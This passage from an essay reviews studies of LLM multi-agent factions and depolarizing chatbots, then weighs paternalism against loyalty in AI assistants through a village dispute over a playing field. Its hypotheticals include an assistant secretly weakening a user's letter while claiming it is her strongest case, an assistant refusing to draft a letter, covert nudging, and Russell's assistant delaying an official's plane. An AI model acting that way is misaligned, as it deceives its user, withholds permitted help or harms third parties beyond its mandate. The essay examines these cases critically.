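Labels can disrupt cooperation even when agents gain nothing by taking sides. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9 to 25 agents to elect a leader or agree on which members to remove. The agents came from several model families, such as Gemma and Qwen, but they shared a single goal, and none received a reward for supporting its own family.

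When agents could see each other's model family, they split into factions that followed the labels. This happened in all 24 versions of the experiment with family labels and in none of the 12 without them. On average, the labelled groups needed 30 percent more rounds, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. The factions still followed the labels when the researchers shuffled them so that every agent had the wrong one, or replaced the family names with colours. The prompt therefore caused the split, not any resemblance between agents built on the same model.

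Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding labels that agents don't need. This would be easy in a team of programming agents, but harder in a negotiation, where the village's assistant has to know that it is dealing with the estate's. The assistants could still check whether a piece of evidence was true without seeing who supplied it.

Factions can occasionally be useful. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents built on very small models compete for a limited resource, using software that let them form tribes in some runs but not others. Tribes made overload less common when the resource was scarce, because they limited how many agents rushed for it at once, but slightly more common when it was plentiful.

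### From a small bias to a divided population

The effects of a fixed bias can also spread through a population. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 agents that exchanged opinions and learned whom to trust. Each agent belonged to one of two groups, and the group labels had nothing to do with the issues they discussed. The researchers gave some agents a bias that made messages from their own group seem more agreeable than they were, and messages from the other group seem less agreeable than they were.

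In this model, agreement builds trust, and an agent moves towards the opinions of those it trusts and away from the opinions of those it distrusts. A biased agent may register an outsider's reasonable point as disagreement, trust the outsider less, and then learn the opposite of what the outsider says next.

The result depended on how strong the bias was and how many agents had it. With little bias, the population still split into two camps, but the camps were unrelated to the group labels. With more bias, both opinions and trust divided along group lines. When the bias was very strong, agents trusted insiders and distrusted outsiders regardless of their opinions.

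The simulation shows how groups could drift apart while every agent's bias stayed the same. For example, if enough villagers' assistants discounted what the estate's assistants told them, the two sides could lose the trust they needed to make a deal, even if no villager had come to care less about the estate. The simulation does not show how biased real assistants are, because the researchers chose the bias themselves. Its agents also followed simple mathematical rules, although Caticha and colleagues found that a language model changed its opinions and its trust in broadly similar ways.

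## Assistants designed to encourage cooperation across groups

Designers can also build an assistant to make its user more cooperative with outsiders. Several research teams tested such designs between 2023 and 2026, mostly on American Democrats and Republicans. Their chatbots often made people feel warmer towards the other side straight away, but most of the warmth had gone when researchers checked again a week or more later. Few teams tested whether people would give anything up for an outsider.

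### Opponents who agree and allies who don't

People expect political opponents to disagree with them and allies to agree. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested whether a chatbot could reduce affective polarization by breaking those expectations. Each of 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote their view on it. They then discussed it for up to four exchanges with GPT-4.1, which spoke as a supporter of one of the two parties. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant, which is hard to do with human partners because a person's party usually predicts their opinions.

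The table compares three of the chatbots with the fourth, an ally that agreed. Warmth is in points out of 100, and satisfaction is on a five-point scale.

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth between parties | Warmth towards own party | Warmth towards other party | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing opponent | −5.3 | −1.0 | +4.3 | −0.28 |
| Disagreeing ally | −3.1 | −2.3 | +0.8 | −0.80 |
| Disagreeing opponent | −3.0 | −0.7 | +2.3 | −0.71 |

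(The +0.8 and −0.7 follow from the other figures in their rows.)

The opponent who agreed worked best, cutting the gap by about a ninth, mainly because people felt more warmly towards the other party. The ally who disagreed mostly made people feel less warmly towards their own party, which does little to help outsiders directly.

Cooling could still change how people treat outsiders. In the game with four pools, a user with a = 1 and b = 0.2 helps only insiders. If a falls to 0.6 while b stays the same, helping everyone becomes slightly better than helping only insiders, at 1.44 per unit compared with 1.40. But if a falls to 0.2, the user keeps the money. Ratings of warmth don't translate directly into these weights, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these changes, if either, took place.

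The result for the disagreeing opponent is less reliable. It disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position, and it may partly reflect the chatbot's instructions to stay civil. The experiment also had no group without a conversation, so some of the differences in the table may come from the agreeing ally making people more partisan.

Participants' own positions did not change significantly, but their views of where the parties stood did. Those whose opponent agreed with them placed the other party 11.3 points closer to themselves. The experiment determined the chatbot's position, so their view of the other party may not have become more accurate. If a chatbot played an estate parent who thought the village should keep its Saturdays, the villager might feel more friendly toward the estate but be unprepared for what its families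 actually want.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again. The differences had disappeared, except that people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw their party's views as about 4 points further from their own.

Participants were also less satisfied with all three of these conversations than with the agreeing ally, although the agreeing opponent was rated almost as highly. Those who had talked to an opponent were less willing to discuss politics with the other party in future than those who had talked to an ally were to discuss it with their own. The chatbot may not have caused this difference, because the two groups were asked about different parties.

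### A stand-in for the other side

Many people avoid political opponents, and a chatbot may be easier to talk to because it won't judge them. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with chatbots that answered as typical supporters of the other party. In the first, 608 Americans repeatedly chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration and a period of reflecting on their own death. The researchers adjusted the length of the reflection until the two options seemed equally unpleasant. On average, a conversation with a human opponent was as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of reflection, compared with 5.06 minutes for a conversation with a chatbot.

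A minority with a very strong aversion probably raised these averages. In a later experiment, 61 percent of people who had only chatted about cats and dogs preferred three minutes with a human opponent to three minutes thinking about death.

The chatbots seem to work largely by correcting false beliefs. In the second experiment, Democrats thought that the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, but the average Republican moderately supported them. After the 500 participants spent ten minutes with GPT-4o playing an opponent, their estimates of the other party's views were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and they felt 4.3 points warmer towards that party. This experiment had no control group, so the change in beliefs is less certain than the later results on warmth.

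GPT-4o exaggerated both parties' positions. Its simulated Republican scored 3.1 on the environmental scale, compared with an average of 3.7 for real Republicans, but the Democrats' guesses had been even lower. A chatbot can therefore improve people's beliefs if it is less wrong than they are. A villager who knew several estate families well might learn less from the chatbot, or end up with a less accurate idea of what those families think.

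Two experiments with control groups found larger immediate effects. In one, with 679 Democrats, those who had talked to a chatbot playing a Republican rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 for those who had talked about pets or played Space Invaders. In the other, with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute version of the conversation raised warmth by almost 10 points. A week later, the effect was only 1 point and not statistically significant, but an analysis better suited to the many ratings near zero found that about a fifth of the original effect remained.

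Lira Luttges and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot changed what people would do. They asked 1,069 Democrats and Republicans to choose between talking to a real political opponent for three minutes and reflecting on death for three minutes, and participants had to do whatever they chose. After talking to a political chatbot, 67 percent chose the opponent, compared with 61 percent after talking about pets. This result matters more than a warmer rating because choosing the opponent meant accepting an awkward conversation, but the conversation was short and participants made the choice right after the chat.

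A language model's picture of a typical outsider can be wrong, so Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnvoy*, based their agent on what outsiders had said. They recorded three Chinese students in Japan discussing how Chinese and Japanese students could share a dormitory, then gave Gemini 3 Pro the transcript and the students' self-introductions and proposals. The resulting agent, GroupEnvoy, spoke for the Chinese students while small groups of Japanese students worked on the same problem. Other groups read the material as a document instead. Two of the Chinese students later checked the agent's 30 responses. One judged 29 consistent with their discussion or views, and the other judged 28 consistent.

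The experiment had 17 Japanese participants, so it could detect only very large differences between the effects of the agent and the document. Anxiety about dealing with Chinese students fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale among those who used the agent and by 0.34 among those who read the document, but this difference was not statistically significant. The agent's users had started out more anxious, so both groups ended at almost the same level.

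In interviews after the session, everyone said the format was easier than they expected a direct meeting to be, but three of the nine users had largely left perspective-taking to the agent. One said she had assumed GroupEnvoy would take the Chinese students' point of view for her. Some users also found it too accommodating. The agent tended to summarise the Chinese students' views collectively, whereas most people who read the document could picture the students as individuals. If an agent always spoke for the estate, the villager might stop asking herself how a proposal would look to the families there.

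### Arguing with the other side

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, expected people to persuade themselves by defending a view they reject in a debate with an AI, as teachers often hope students will in classroom debates. They asked 469 Americans to argue with GPT-5.1 about an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. Some defended their own view and the rest argued against it. Another 58 people wrote an essay alone.

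Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who defended their own view showed a greater fall in affective polarization than those who played devil's advocate (d = 0.21), and their opinions moved further towards the other side (d = 0.20). The likely explanation is that the AI always argued against the position the participant was defending. People who defended their own view therefore heard a good case against it, while those playing devil's advocate heard an eloquent case for what they already believed. If the villager practised the estate's arguments while her assistant argued for the village, this could have much the same effect as talking to an assistant that agreed with her.

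People asked to argue against their own view did better when the AI looked for common ground than when it tried to win (d = 0.26). The AI's style made no significant difference to people defending their own view. About 17 percent of those asked to argue against their own view never did so, which may have made this task look less effective than it is.

It is less clear that people need an AI to become less polarized. Those who defended their own view against the AI became less polarized than those who defended it in an essay (d = 0.33), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Their support for democratic norms also fell relative to the essay writers' (d = 0.35). That measure was better at detecting declines than improvements, because 44 percent of the ratings started at the maximum.

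Two weeks later, 350 participants came back to repeat the exercise with a new topic. By then, the earlier reduction in affective polarization had disappeared among people who had defended their own view. The devil's advocates had become slightly better at seeing other people's perspectives since the first session, perhaps because they had kept thinking about the arguments they had come up with themselves. The evidence for this improvement came from an unplanned analysis with only ten essay writers for comparison, so it needs repeating. Participants also rated the mental effort of arguing with the AI at 7 out of 9, and Zhu and colleagues paid them $24 an hour.

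In these experiments, a move towards the other side counts as a success. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, reject that goal for disputes over questions such as abortion, where each side may have coherent values that the other doesn't share. They point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of opinions about immigration may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to the machine. They designed their prototype, CONSIDER, to help people understand their own values and where those conflict with an opponent's. They take this aim from John Stuart Mill, who argued that people who never meet serious opposition hold their beliefs out of habit.

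CONSIDER has five stages. The user chooses a topic and narrows it to a specific question. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to correct. A separate agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, including the commitments the opponent would not give up. Another agent uses this profile to argue with the user and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or values. Finally, the system shows the user where they agreed and disagreed with the opponent, which moral concerns came up, and how willing they were to admit uncertainty.

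Writing the opponent's profile in advance helps keep the chatbot from mirroring the user. If it made up the opposing case during the conversation, it might gradually adapt that case to the user's wording and assumptions, until the villager was arguing with an estate resident who thought much as she did.

Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and helped identify its risks, but its designers have not yet tested whether it helps users. The designers worry that people might prefer it to arguing with other people, or adopt the AI's account of their values as their own. Attacking a belief central to someone's identity could also make them hold it more firmly.

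### Redrawing the group

A designer can also try to change whom people count as insiders, without trying to change their opinions. If people favour their own group, they should treat outsiders better once they see them as members of that group. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, tried this with white Americans and immigrants from Latin America. Over five rounds of conversation, GPT-4o argued to some participants that everyone in the country shares a common identity, to others that immigrants have a dual identity as Americans and Latin Americans, and to a third set that the two groups are separate and hard to reconcile. A control group talked about technology.

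After the conversations about a common or dual identity, participants were about 0.3 standard deviations less inclined to see immigrants as a separate group, but no more inclined to see everyone as a single group. The conversation that stressed separateness had no significant effect on how people saw immigrants, which is mildly reassuring about the risk from chatbots built to divide people.

The effect on helping was much weaker. On a seven-point scale, willingness to take action for immigrants, such as by signing a petition, averaged 3.85 after the common-identity conversation and 3.45 in the control group (p = 0.032), but the overall test across the four groups was not significant. None of the conversations significantly changed people's willingness to donate. The researchers also invited participants to leave an email address with three organisations that help immigrants. Participants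 signed up with an average of 0.30 organisations after the common-identity conversation, 0.31 after the dual-identity one and 0.27 in the control group, differences that could easily be due to chance.

Even the small effect on willingness to act is doubtful. Jeboda and colleagues excluded people who misidentified the chatbot's main topic, which removed about 35 percent of the common-identity group but only 2 percent of the control group and left 658 people. Those who remained in the common-identity group may have been unusually attentive or unusually open to the chatbot's message. The researchers also did not follow up with participants.

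Redrawing a group also raises the question of who defines it. Jeboda and colleagues cite research suggesting that majorities tend to treat their own habits as the standard for a shared identity and look down on people who differ. If an assistant reminded the villager that the village and the estate are one parish, she might agree and conclude that the newcomers should respect the parish's customs, including who uses the field on Saturdays.

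### Agents that give to outsiders

An agent can also encourage people to reciprocate by being generous to them first. Igwe and Durrheim (2024), in *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism*, tested this with students in a game with two groups of four players. In each round, every player had to give one token, worth real money, to any player, including themselves. Up to two players in each group were artificial agents, but the researchers told participants that everyone was human. The two experiments had 640 human participants, since the paper's total of 880 players includes 240 agents.

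In the first experiment, the agents always gave to outsiders. People in groups with fewer agents favoured their own group less, apparently because they were returning gifts from the other group. People did not copy the generosity of the agents in their own group, and gave those agents less than they gave the group's human members.

Igwe and Durrheim think that people withheld tokens from the agents for breaking the norm of favouring one's own group. They may be right, since participants rated these agents as less fair than human insiders. But the agents never gave insiders anything, so insiders also had no gifts to return. The experiment also had no games without agents, so it can't show whether the agents made their own group more partial.

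The agents in the second experiment were more selective. Each tried to predict which outsiders would return a gift and gave its token to one of them, or to an insider if it found none. About 70 percent of the agents' tokens went to outsiders. People favoured their own group less in games with these agents than in games without them, and the effect grew over the 15 rounds. Insiders no longer withheld tokens from the agents, and participants rated the agents as fairer and more human than the people.

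The agents still didn't persuade people to follow their example. When only one group had agents, favouritism fell mainly in the other group, which was receiving the agents' gifts. This fits the reciprocity account of favouritism.

Unlike a rating of warmth, each token was a loss to the giver. But the giver lost exactly as much as the outsider gained, whereas universal cooperation also benefits the giver's own side. Igwe and Durrheim did not test whether people stayed generous after the agents left, or whether the agents would have had the same effect if people had known what the agents were. In the dispute over the field, the villager's assistant could start by offering the estate a weekday evening, and the estate might well offer something back. Her neighbours might be unhappy with her if the assistant never did anything for them.

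### Mediators

A mediator helps both sides find something they can accept, rather than trying to change how one side feels. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Google DeepMind researchers tested in 2023 and described in 2024.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how one such system works. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them, based on that member's written opinion. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. The members then write criticisms, which the system uses to produce a revised statement in the same way.

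Suppose three villagers and two estate residents rank three statements. Statement A lets the village keep Saturday mornings, B has the two sides alternate, and C gives them to the estate. Two villagers rank these A, B, C, the third ranks them B, A, C, and both residents rank them C, B, A. Statement B beats each of the others by three votes to two, even though only one person ranks it first. If the third villager also preferred A to B, A would beat both of the others, so the compromise wins the election only if someone in the majority prefers it.

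The real system's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many participants held them, and its revised statements gave the minority extra weight. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups also became less divided on the questions they discussed.

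*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 British participants as a representative sample, but Tessler and colleagues report that they trained the system on a convenience sample and later repeated their findings with a representative one. The groups had at most five members, who held different opinions but were not necessarily from rival groups.

The participants also never talked to each other. This made it easier for them to be frank, but Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it may have kept them from building the trust, empathy and reciprocity that can develop face to face. The village and the estate could both approve a well-written statement about sharing the field and still not trust each other enough to keep to it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an objection from Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict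 with Habermas's own view of what deliberation is for.

More recent proposals try to include more people. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement at each table, and then repeating the process with groups of tables. Nobody has shown that the final statement would be useful, and it might end up short and bland. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people would still have to read, write and come back as the discussion developed, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time, but residents would have even less contact with each other.

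An AI facilitator can instead support a live discussion. Hata and colleagues cite an experiment in Afghanistan in which such a facilitator reduced the prejudice and anxiety that people from different ethnic groups felt toward one another. This depended on the participants sharing a language and being willing to talk, which might also be true of the villagers and the estate's families.

### Warmer feelings and costly cooperation

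Two of these designs changed choices that required people to give something up. Igwe and Durrheim's agents changed whom people gave tokens to, and Lira Luttges and colleagues' chatbots led a few more people to talk to an opponent. Neither result shows that people would accept a worse timetable for their own side because they cared more about the other side. The game with four pools could test this more directly, but none of these teams used it.

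Repeating the conversations might make the effects last. Kim et al. and Lira Luttges et al. both suggest trying this, and a chatbot is always available. However, *Why Depolarization is Hard* found that repeating other treatments did not make their effects last much longer. A short-lived effect may be more useful if it leads to something that lasts, such as a first meeting between the villager and a family from the estate.

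| Design | Measured outcome | Duration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing opponent or disagreeing ally | Gap in warmth down 5.3 or 3.1 points | Gone after a month | No group without a conversation |
| Chatbot as a typical opponent | Warmth up about 10 points; 6 more people in 100 chose to meet a real opponent | Most warmth gone in a week; choice measured only once | The choice cost only a few minutes |
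| GroupEnvoy | Less anxiety, but not significantly less than with a document | No follow-up | 17 participants, some of whom left perspective-taking to the agent |
| Arguing one's own side against an AI | Affective polarization fell more than when arguing the other side | Gone after two weeks | Few people in the comparison without AI |
| CONSIDER | None yet | Unknown | Effects on users untested |
| Common or dual identity | Immigrants seemed less separate; no more sign-ups to help them | No follow-up | Far more people excluded from some groups than others |
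| Agents that give to outsiders | Smaller share of tokens to insiders | Within a 15-round game | Participants thought the agents were human |
| Habermas Machine | Statements that people preferred; less division on the issue | Measured during the sessions | Participants never met |

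## Whether steering users toward other groups is paternalistic

A design that made the villager more generous to the estate could still wrong her, because she asked for help with a dispute, not for help changing her attitude. Suppose she wants a letter to the council opposing the estate's request for half of the weekend slots. She asks the assistant to say that teenagers from the estate broke the goalposts last winter, though she has no idea who did it. She hasn't considered that the estate's children have nowhere else to play. The assistant could write what she asked for, leave out the accusation, mention the children's situation, or tone the letter down without telling her. Whether any of this is paternalistic depends on how the assistant does it and why its makers built it that way.

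### What counts as paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people. He counted the pressure of public opinion as compulsion, along with legal penalties, and held that a person's own good, "either physical or moral", was not enough to justify either. He thought others may reason and plead with someone who is making a mistake, and even press unwanted advice on them, as long as that person makes the final decision.

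Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism more exactly in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*. An act towards someone is paternalistic if it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, they haven't consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will promote their welfare, values or interests.

The interference condition is the hardest to apply. Lying to people usually meets it, and so does withholding information they have a right to. But suppose a father doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to another child to spend on the first child's behalf. Dworkin doubts that this interferes with the first child's liberty, since that child had no claim to the money.

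An assistant that openly declines to write a letter for the villager is like the father if she can easily write it herself or use another assistant. Declining would come closer to interfering with her liberty if every assistant declined and the council paid attention only to polished letters. An assistant that tells her it has made her strongest case when it has made a weaker one interferes with her liberty whether or not she has those alternatives, because it deceives her.

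### Three reasons for restraint

A company might restrict a loyal assistant for the user's own good, to protect outsiders, or to make the user a better person. The paternalism objection applies fully only to the first reason.

If the council knows that a storm broke the goalposts, the accusation will embarrass the villager. An assistant that secretly removed the accusation just to spare her that embarrassment would meet all of Dworkin's conditions. Some philosophers accept a limited, "soft" paternalism. In Mill's example, someone is about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn them in a language they understand, a soft paternalist would hold them back just long enough to find out whether they know about the danger. An assistant rarely has this excuse, because it can tell the villager that she has no evidence and ask what she wants to do.

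Mill also argued that people know their own circumstances far better than anyone who might overrule them. An assistant with years of the villager's messages could weaken this argument, although models often misjudged students' politics from their chat histories. Mill's other argument is that a person's way of living is best because it is their own, so even a perfectly informed assistant would take something from the villager by deciding for her.

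Removing the accusation to protect the estate's teenagers is not paternalistic, because it isn't for her benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about pictures of starving infants that encourage people to give to Oxfam, which are meant to help the infants, not the donors. Mill's principle allows interference to prevent harm to others, but he didn't think that harm always justified it. He wrote that once someone's conduct damages other people's interests, the question of whether to interfere "becomes open to discussion".

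Mill also thought that society should normally hold people responsible for doing harm, but only exceptionally for failing to prevent it. The accusation in the letter could do harm by getting innocent teenagers into trouble. Leaving out where the children play only fails to help the children, and their parents can tell the council themselves.

A restraint can have several purposes. Removing the accusation protects the villager as well as the teenagers, but protecting the teenagers would be reason enough. The paternalism objection is more serious when the case for protecting other people is weak. For example, a company might design an assistant to discourage her from campaigning at all because campaigning makes her anxious, and add that her campaigning also annoys the estate.

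A company might instead want to make the villager less partial. Dworkin calls interference for the sake of someone's moral welfare "moral paternalism". He distinguishes between improving a person's character so that her life goes better and making her a better person even if her life goes no better. Plato thought wrongdoing damages the soul, and a company that agreed with him could say it was acting for her good. A company without that belief would be closer to moralism, the view that some conduct may be prohibited simply because it is wrong. It would have to show that favouring her village is wrong and explain why a software company should be the one to correct it.

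Mill thought moral improvement was a good reason to talk to adults, but not to compel them. He wrote that people owe each other help in telling better from worse. An assistant that openly argued for sharing the field would be well within the limits he set, even if the argument annoyed the villager.

### The case for taking sides

The villager's partiality may not be a fault. Lange (2022) describes partiality as the special concern people show for themselves and for those with whom they have a special personal relationship. Most people think it is sometimes a duty. A father would be neglecting his children if he gave them no more attention than he gave strangers' children.

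Philosophers disagree about whether the reasons for partiality come from the people we care about, our own projects, or our relationships. Scheffler (2004) argues in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons* that relationships and projects can both justify partiality, and that this is compatible with any reasonable idea of ethics as universal. The villager has reasons of both kinds, because she has known her neighbours for years and has worked hard for the field. The estate's families have similar reasons to favour each other, so everyone can follow the same principle while helping different people.

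Scheffler also holds that some relationships are valuable in themselves and create special responsibilities that don't derive from a more general duty. If he is right, the villager owes her neighbours something she doesn't owe the estate. An assistant that gave everyone's interests equal weight would then be advising her to neglect an obligation.

This argument does not justify all in-group favouritism. The boys in Tajfel's experiments had no relationship with the unknown members of the Klee group, only a shared label. The argument is also stronger for families than for countries, where most citizens never meet, although they share laws, taxes and institutions. An assistant that took the village's side merely because of a user's postcode would also be favouring a label.

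Loyalty may also be a moral value that some designers fail to recognise. In *When morality opposes justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) argue that political liberals base their morality mainly on preventing harm and being fair, while conservatives also value loyalty to the in-group, respect for authority, and purity. By their account, justice makes up half of liberals' moral world but only a fifth of conservatives', and liberals don't see many of conservatives' other concerns as moral. A design team that thought morality was only about kindness and fairness might therefore treat the villager's loyalty as a bias to remove.

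Greene thinks loyalty, authority and sanctity are poor guides to disputes between groups, because people are loyal to different groups and revere different leaders and beliefs. Haidt and Graham describe what people value, which doesn't show that Greene is wrong about what they ought to value. But if Haidt and Graham are right that conservatives value loyalty more than liberals do, steering users away from it would affect conservatives more, and a company that did so would be taking a political side.

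In *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006) defend the impartialist side against Scheffler. They accept that some relationships are valuable in themselves, but deny that any relationship is valuable unconditionally. On their view, relationships create special responsibilities only if they don't violate certain moral constraints, so loyalty need not conflict with equal concern for everyone. Gang members, for example, may be devoted to each other without owing each other help with a robbery.

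Impartialists can also accept much everyday partiality on practical grounds, since people often know best what their own families and neighbours need. This argument is weaker when one group has fewer people to speak for it. If every villager had a capable assistant and few of the estate's families did, the estate would lose out even though everyone was looking after their own.

Both sides can agree about much of the letter. Neither Scheffler's defence of legitimate partiality nor the impartialist reply gives the villager a reason to accuse teenagers without evidence, and both allow her to argue for Saturday mornings. The two sides are more likely to disagree about whether she should mention the children.

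### Loyal assistants and moral advisers

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, compare AI assistants with doctors and lawyers, who have a duty to put their clients' interests first. They call an AI system loyal to the extent that its makers designed it to prioritise its user's interests, and to minimise and disclose conflicts of interest. They mainly worry about companies that profit at the user's expense, for instance by recommending whichever product pays them most. But a company that secretly steered users for the public good would also mislead people who believed the assistant was working for them.

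An assistant can be too loyal to its user. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a man who has accidentally scheduled dinner with a visiting secretary-general on the same night as his twentieth-anniversary dinner with his wife. His assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's manners and concern for others, as well as his wish to keep the evening free. They admit that this wouldn't restrain the assistant of a user who lacked such concern. They suggest letting users set how much weight their assistants give other people, subject to a required minimum and some hard ethical limits.

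A required minimum is a floor under b, and a very low floor can prevent pointless harm without interfering with loyalty. In the game with four pools, a floor of 0.05 would keep an assistant out of the harmful pool, because the harmless one helps insiders just as much. But it would never make a loyal user help everyone instead of only insiders, since that takes a b above 0.0625 even for someone who gives insiders no weight.

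Most harm in real disputes benefits somebody, so a low floor would allow much of it. With a = 1 and b = 0.05, an assistant would impose almost 20 units of loss on outsiders to gain one unit for an insider. A floor of 1 would prevent this, but it would also make the assistant treat the village and the estate equally, whatever the villager wanted. A limit on particular acts, such as making accusations without evidence, avoids this choice and is easier to explain to users than a number.

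Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose an adviser built on the user's own principles. It would ask users what they consider right in different situations, derive rules from their answers, and rank options by how well they fit those rules. They argue that this would respect people's autonomy and help them live up to their own standards.

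Their adviser would favour nobody unless the user explicitly told it to. If the villager said only that she believed in fair dealing, it would count the estate's children equally with the village's. A personal assistant, by contrast, usually takes its user's side without being told.

A psychopath could use this adviser as easily as anyone else, so Giubilini and Savulescu add "moral filters", which a panel of experts would help choose. These might stop the adviser from recommending killing or stealing, for example. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that the filters don't require proof that morality is objective, because liberal societies already enforce basic rules on people who reject them. The adviser could also encourage users to reconsider their principles by showing them unexpected consequences of those principles.

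In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object that any filter puts some moral principles above others. For instance, a rule against racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses, a kind of partiality that many people defend.

They also argue that people have no fixed set of values to give an adviser. Moral judgements change with experience, circumstances and the way someone frames a question. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to causes and intentions when blaming members of an out-group. If the villager set up her adviser during the quarrel, it might record her anger as one of her principles.

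An adviser could instead keep learning a user's values as they change, as *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* proposes for personalised language models. This leads to what Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the Anchoring Problem. Suppose the villager says in January that she wants to be a good neighbour to everyone, and in June that she wants the estate kept off the field. She may have changed her mind, or she may be in a bad mood. Following her new view could reinforce the mood, but holding her to what she said in January could bind her to beliefs she has given up.

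Lang suggests that the adviser keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and reason with her when they conflict. In June, it would remind the villager of what she said in January and ask what had changed. This gives her a chance to notice her inconsistency without the adviser deciding which version of her is the real one. The approach doesn't help the estate's families if she has always wanted to keep them out.

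In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, Leuenberger (2025) prefers a general adviser that shows users competing views. In Hohnen-Ford and colleagues' summary of the argument, a personalised adviser tends to extend a user's existing commitments cautiously, which leaves less room for moral development. If most of an adviser's information about the villager concerned her defence of the field, the adviser might keep telling her to defend it.

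Lang replies that a general adviser built on one doctrine can never revise it, whereas a personalised one can change with its user. This is a good argument against a chatbot that promotes utilitarianism, but a weaker one against an adviser that presents several views. Lang doubts that any adviser could be fully open, since something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, argues that both personalised and general advisers have fundamental limits because moral values don't form a tidy system.

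### Who sets the default

A friend who keeps mentioning the estate influences one villager, but a company that instructs its assistant to do the same can influence millions of people. One reply is that companies can't avoid having some influence. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of "nudges", point out that any way of presenting choices makes people more likely to pick some of them. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and an assistant has to either mention the estate's children or leave them out. Writing what the user wants is not neutral either, since ordinary drafting help made the British writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment seem more extreme than they were.

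This shows that some influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that hidden influence is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an office where a painting of eyes above the coffee machine led people to pay for their coffee more often. Most of the workers either hadn't noticed the painting or hadn't connected it with payment. The purpose of a health warning on a cigarette packet, by contrast, is obvious. One suggestion is that a hidden nudge limits people's autonomy if finding out about it would lead them to reject it, so that it no longer worked.

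Disclosing a nudge doesn't always make it ineffective. In a study of end-of-life care, a default choice had just as much effect when researchers disclosed that they had chosen it because defaults usually work. An assistant might also be able to explain why it was mentioning the estate's children without losing the benefit.

Users' approval is an unreliable test of whether an influence is fair. In experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum, people on the left supported nudges when the examples served liberal aims and opposed them when the examples served conservative ones. People on the right did the reverse. Designers could instead test for fairness by swapping the sides. If the villager's assistant mentions that the estate's children have nowhere else to play, an estate resident's assistant should mention that the villagers paid for the field.

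OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution both have the assistant serve its user within limits, so it could argue the village's case without disregarding the estate's families. But the companies write these rules themselves and can change them.

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz treats this power as more important than how accurately an adviser models its user. Queloz argues that personalised advisers could entrench domination by turning structural injustices into challenges for individuals. The playing field is a possible example. If the council approved a housing estate without a pitch, an assistant that coached the villager to be more generous would be treating a planning failure as a flaw in her character. Queloz wants the public to be able to contest the norms that govern such advisers.

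In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that his design should rule out interference by third parties if companies follow it. But users who can't see how an assistant works can't hold companies to that design by themselves.

A variety of assistants would limit any one company's power over users' morals. Lehrer (2025), in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, argues against giving all AI the same moral outlook. But variety also lets people choose an assistant that shares their partiality, as most liberals and conservatives did when a study by He and colleagues offered them a choice of fact-checking chatbots.

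### What people want

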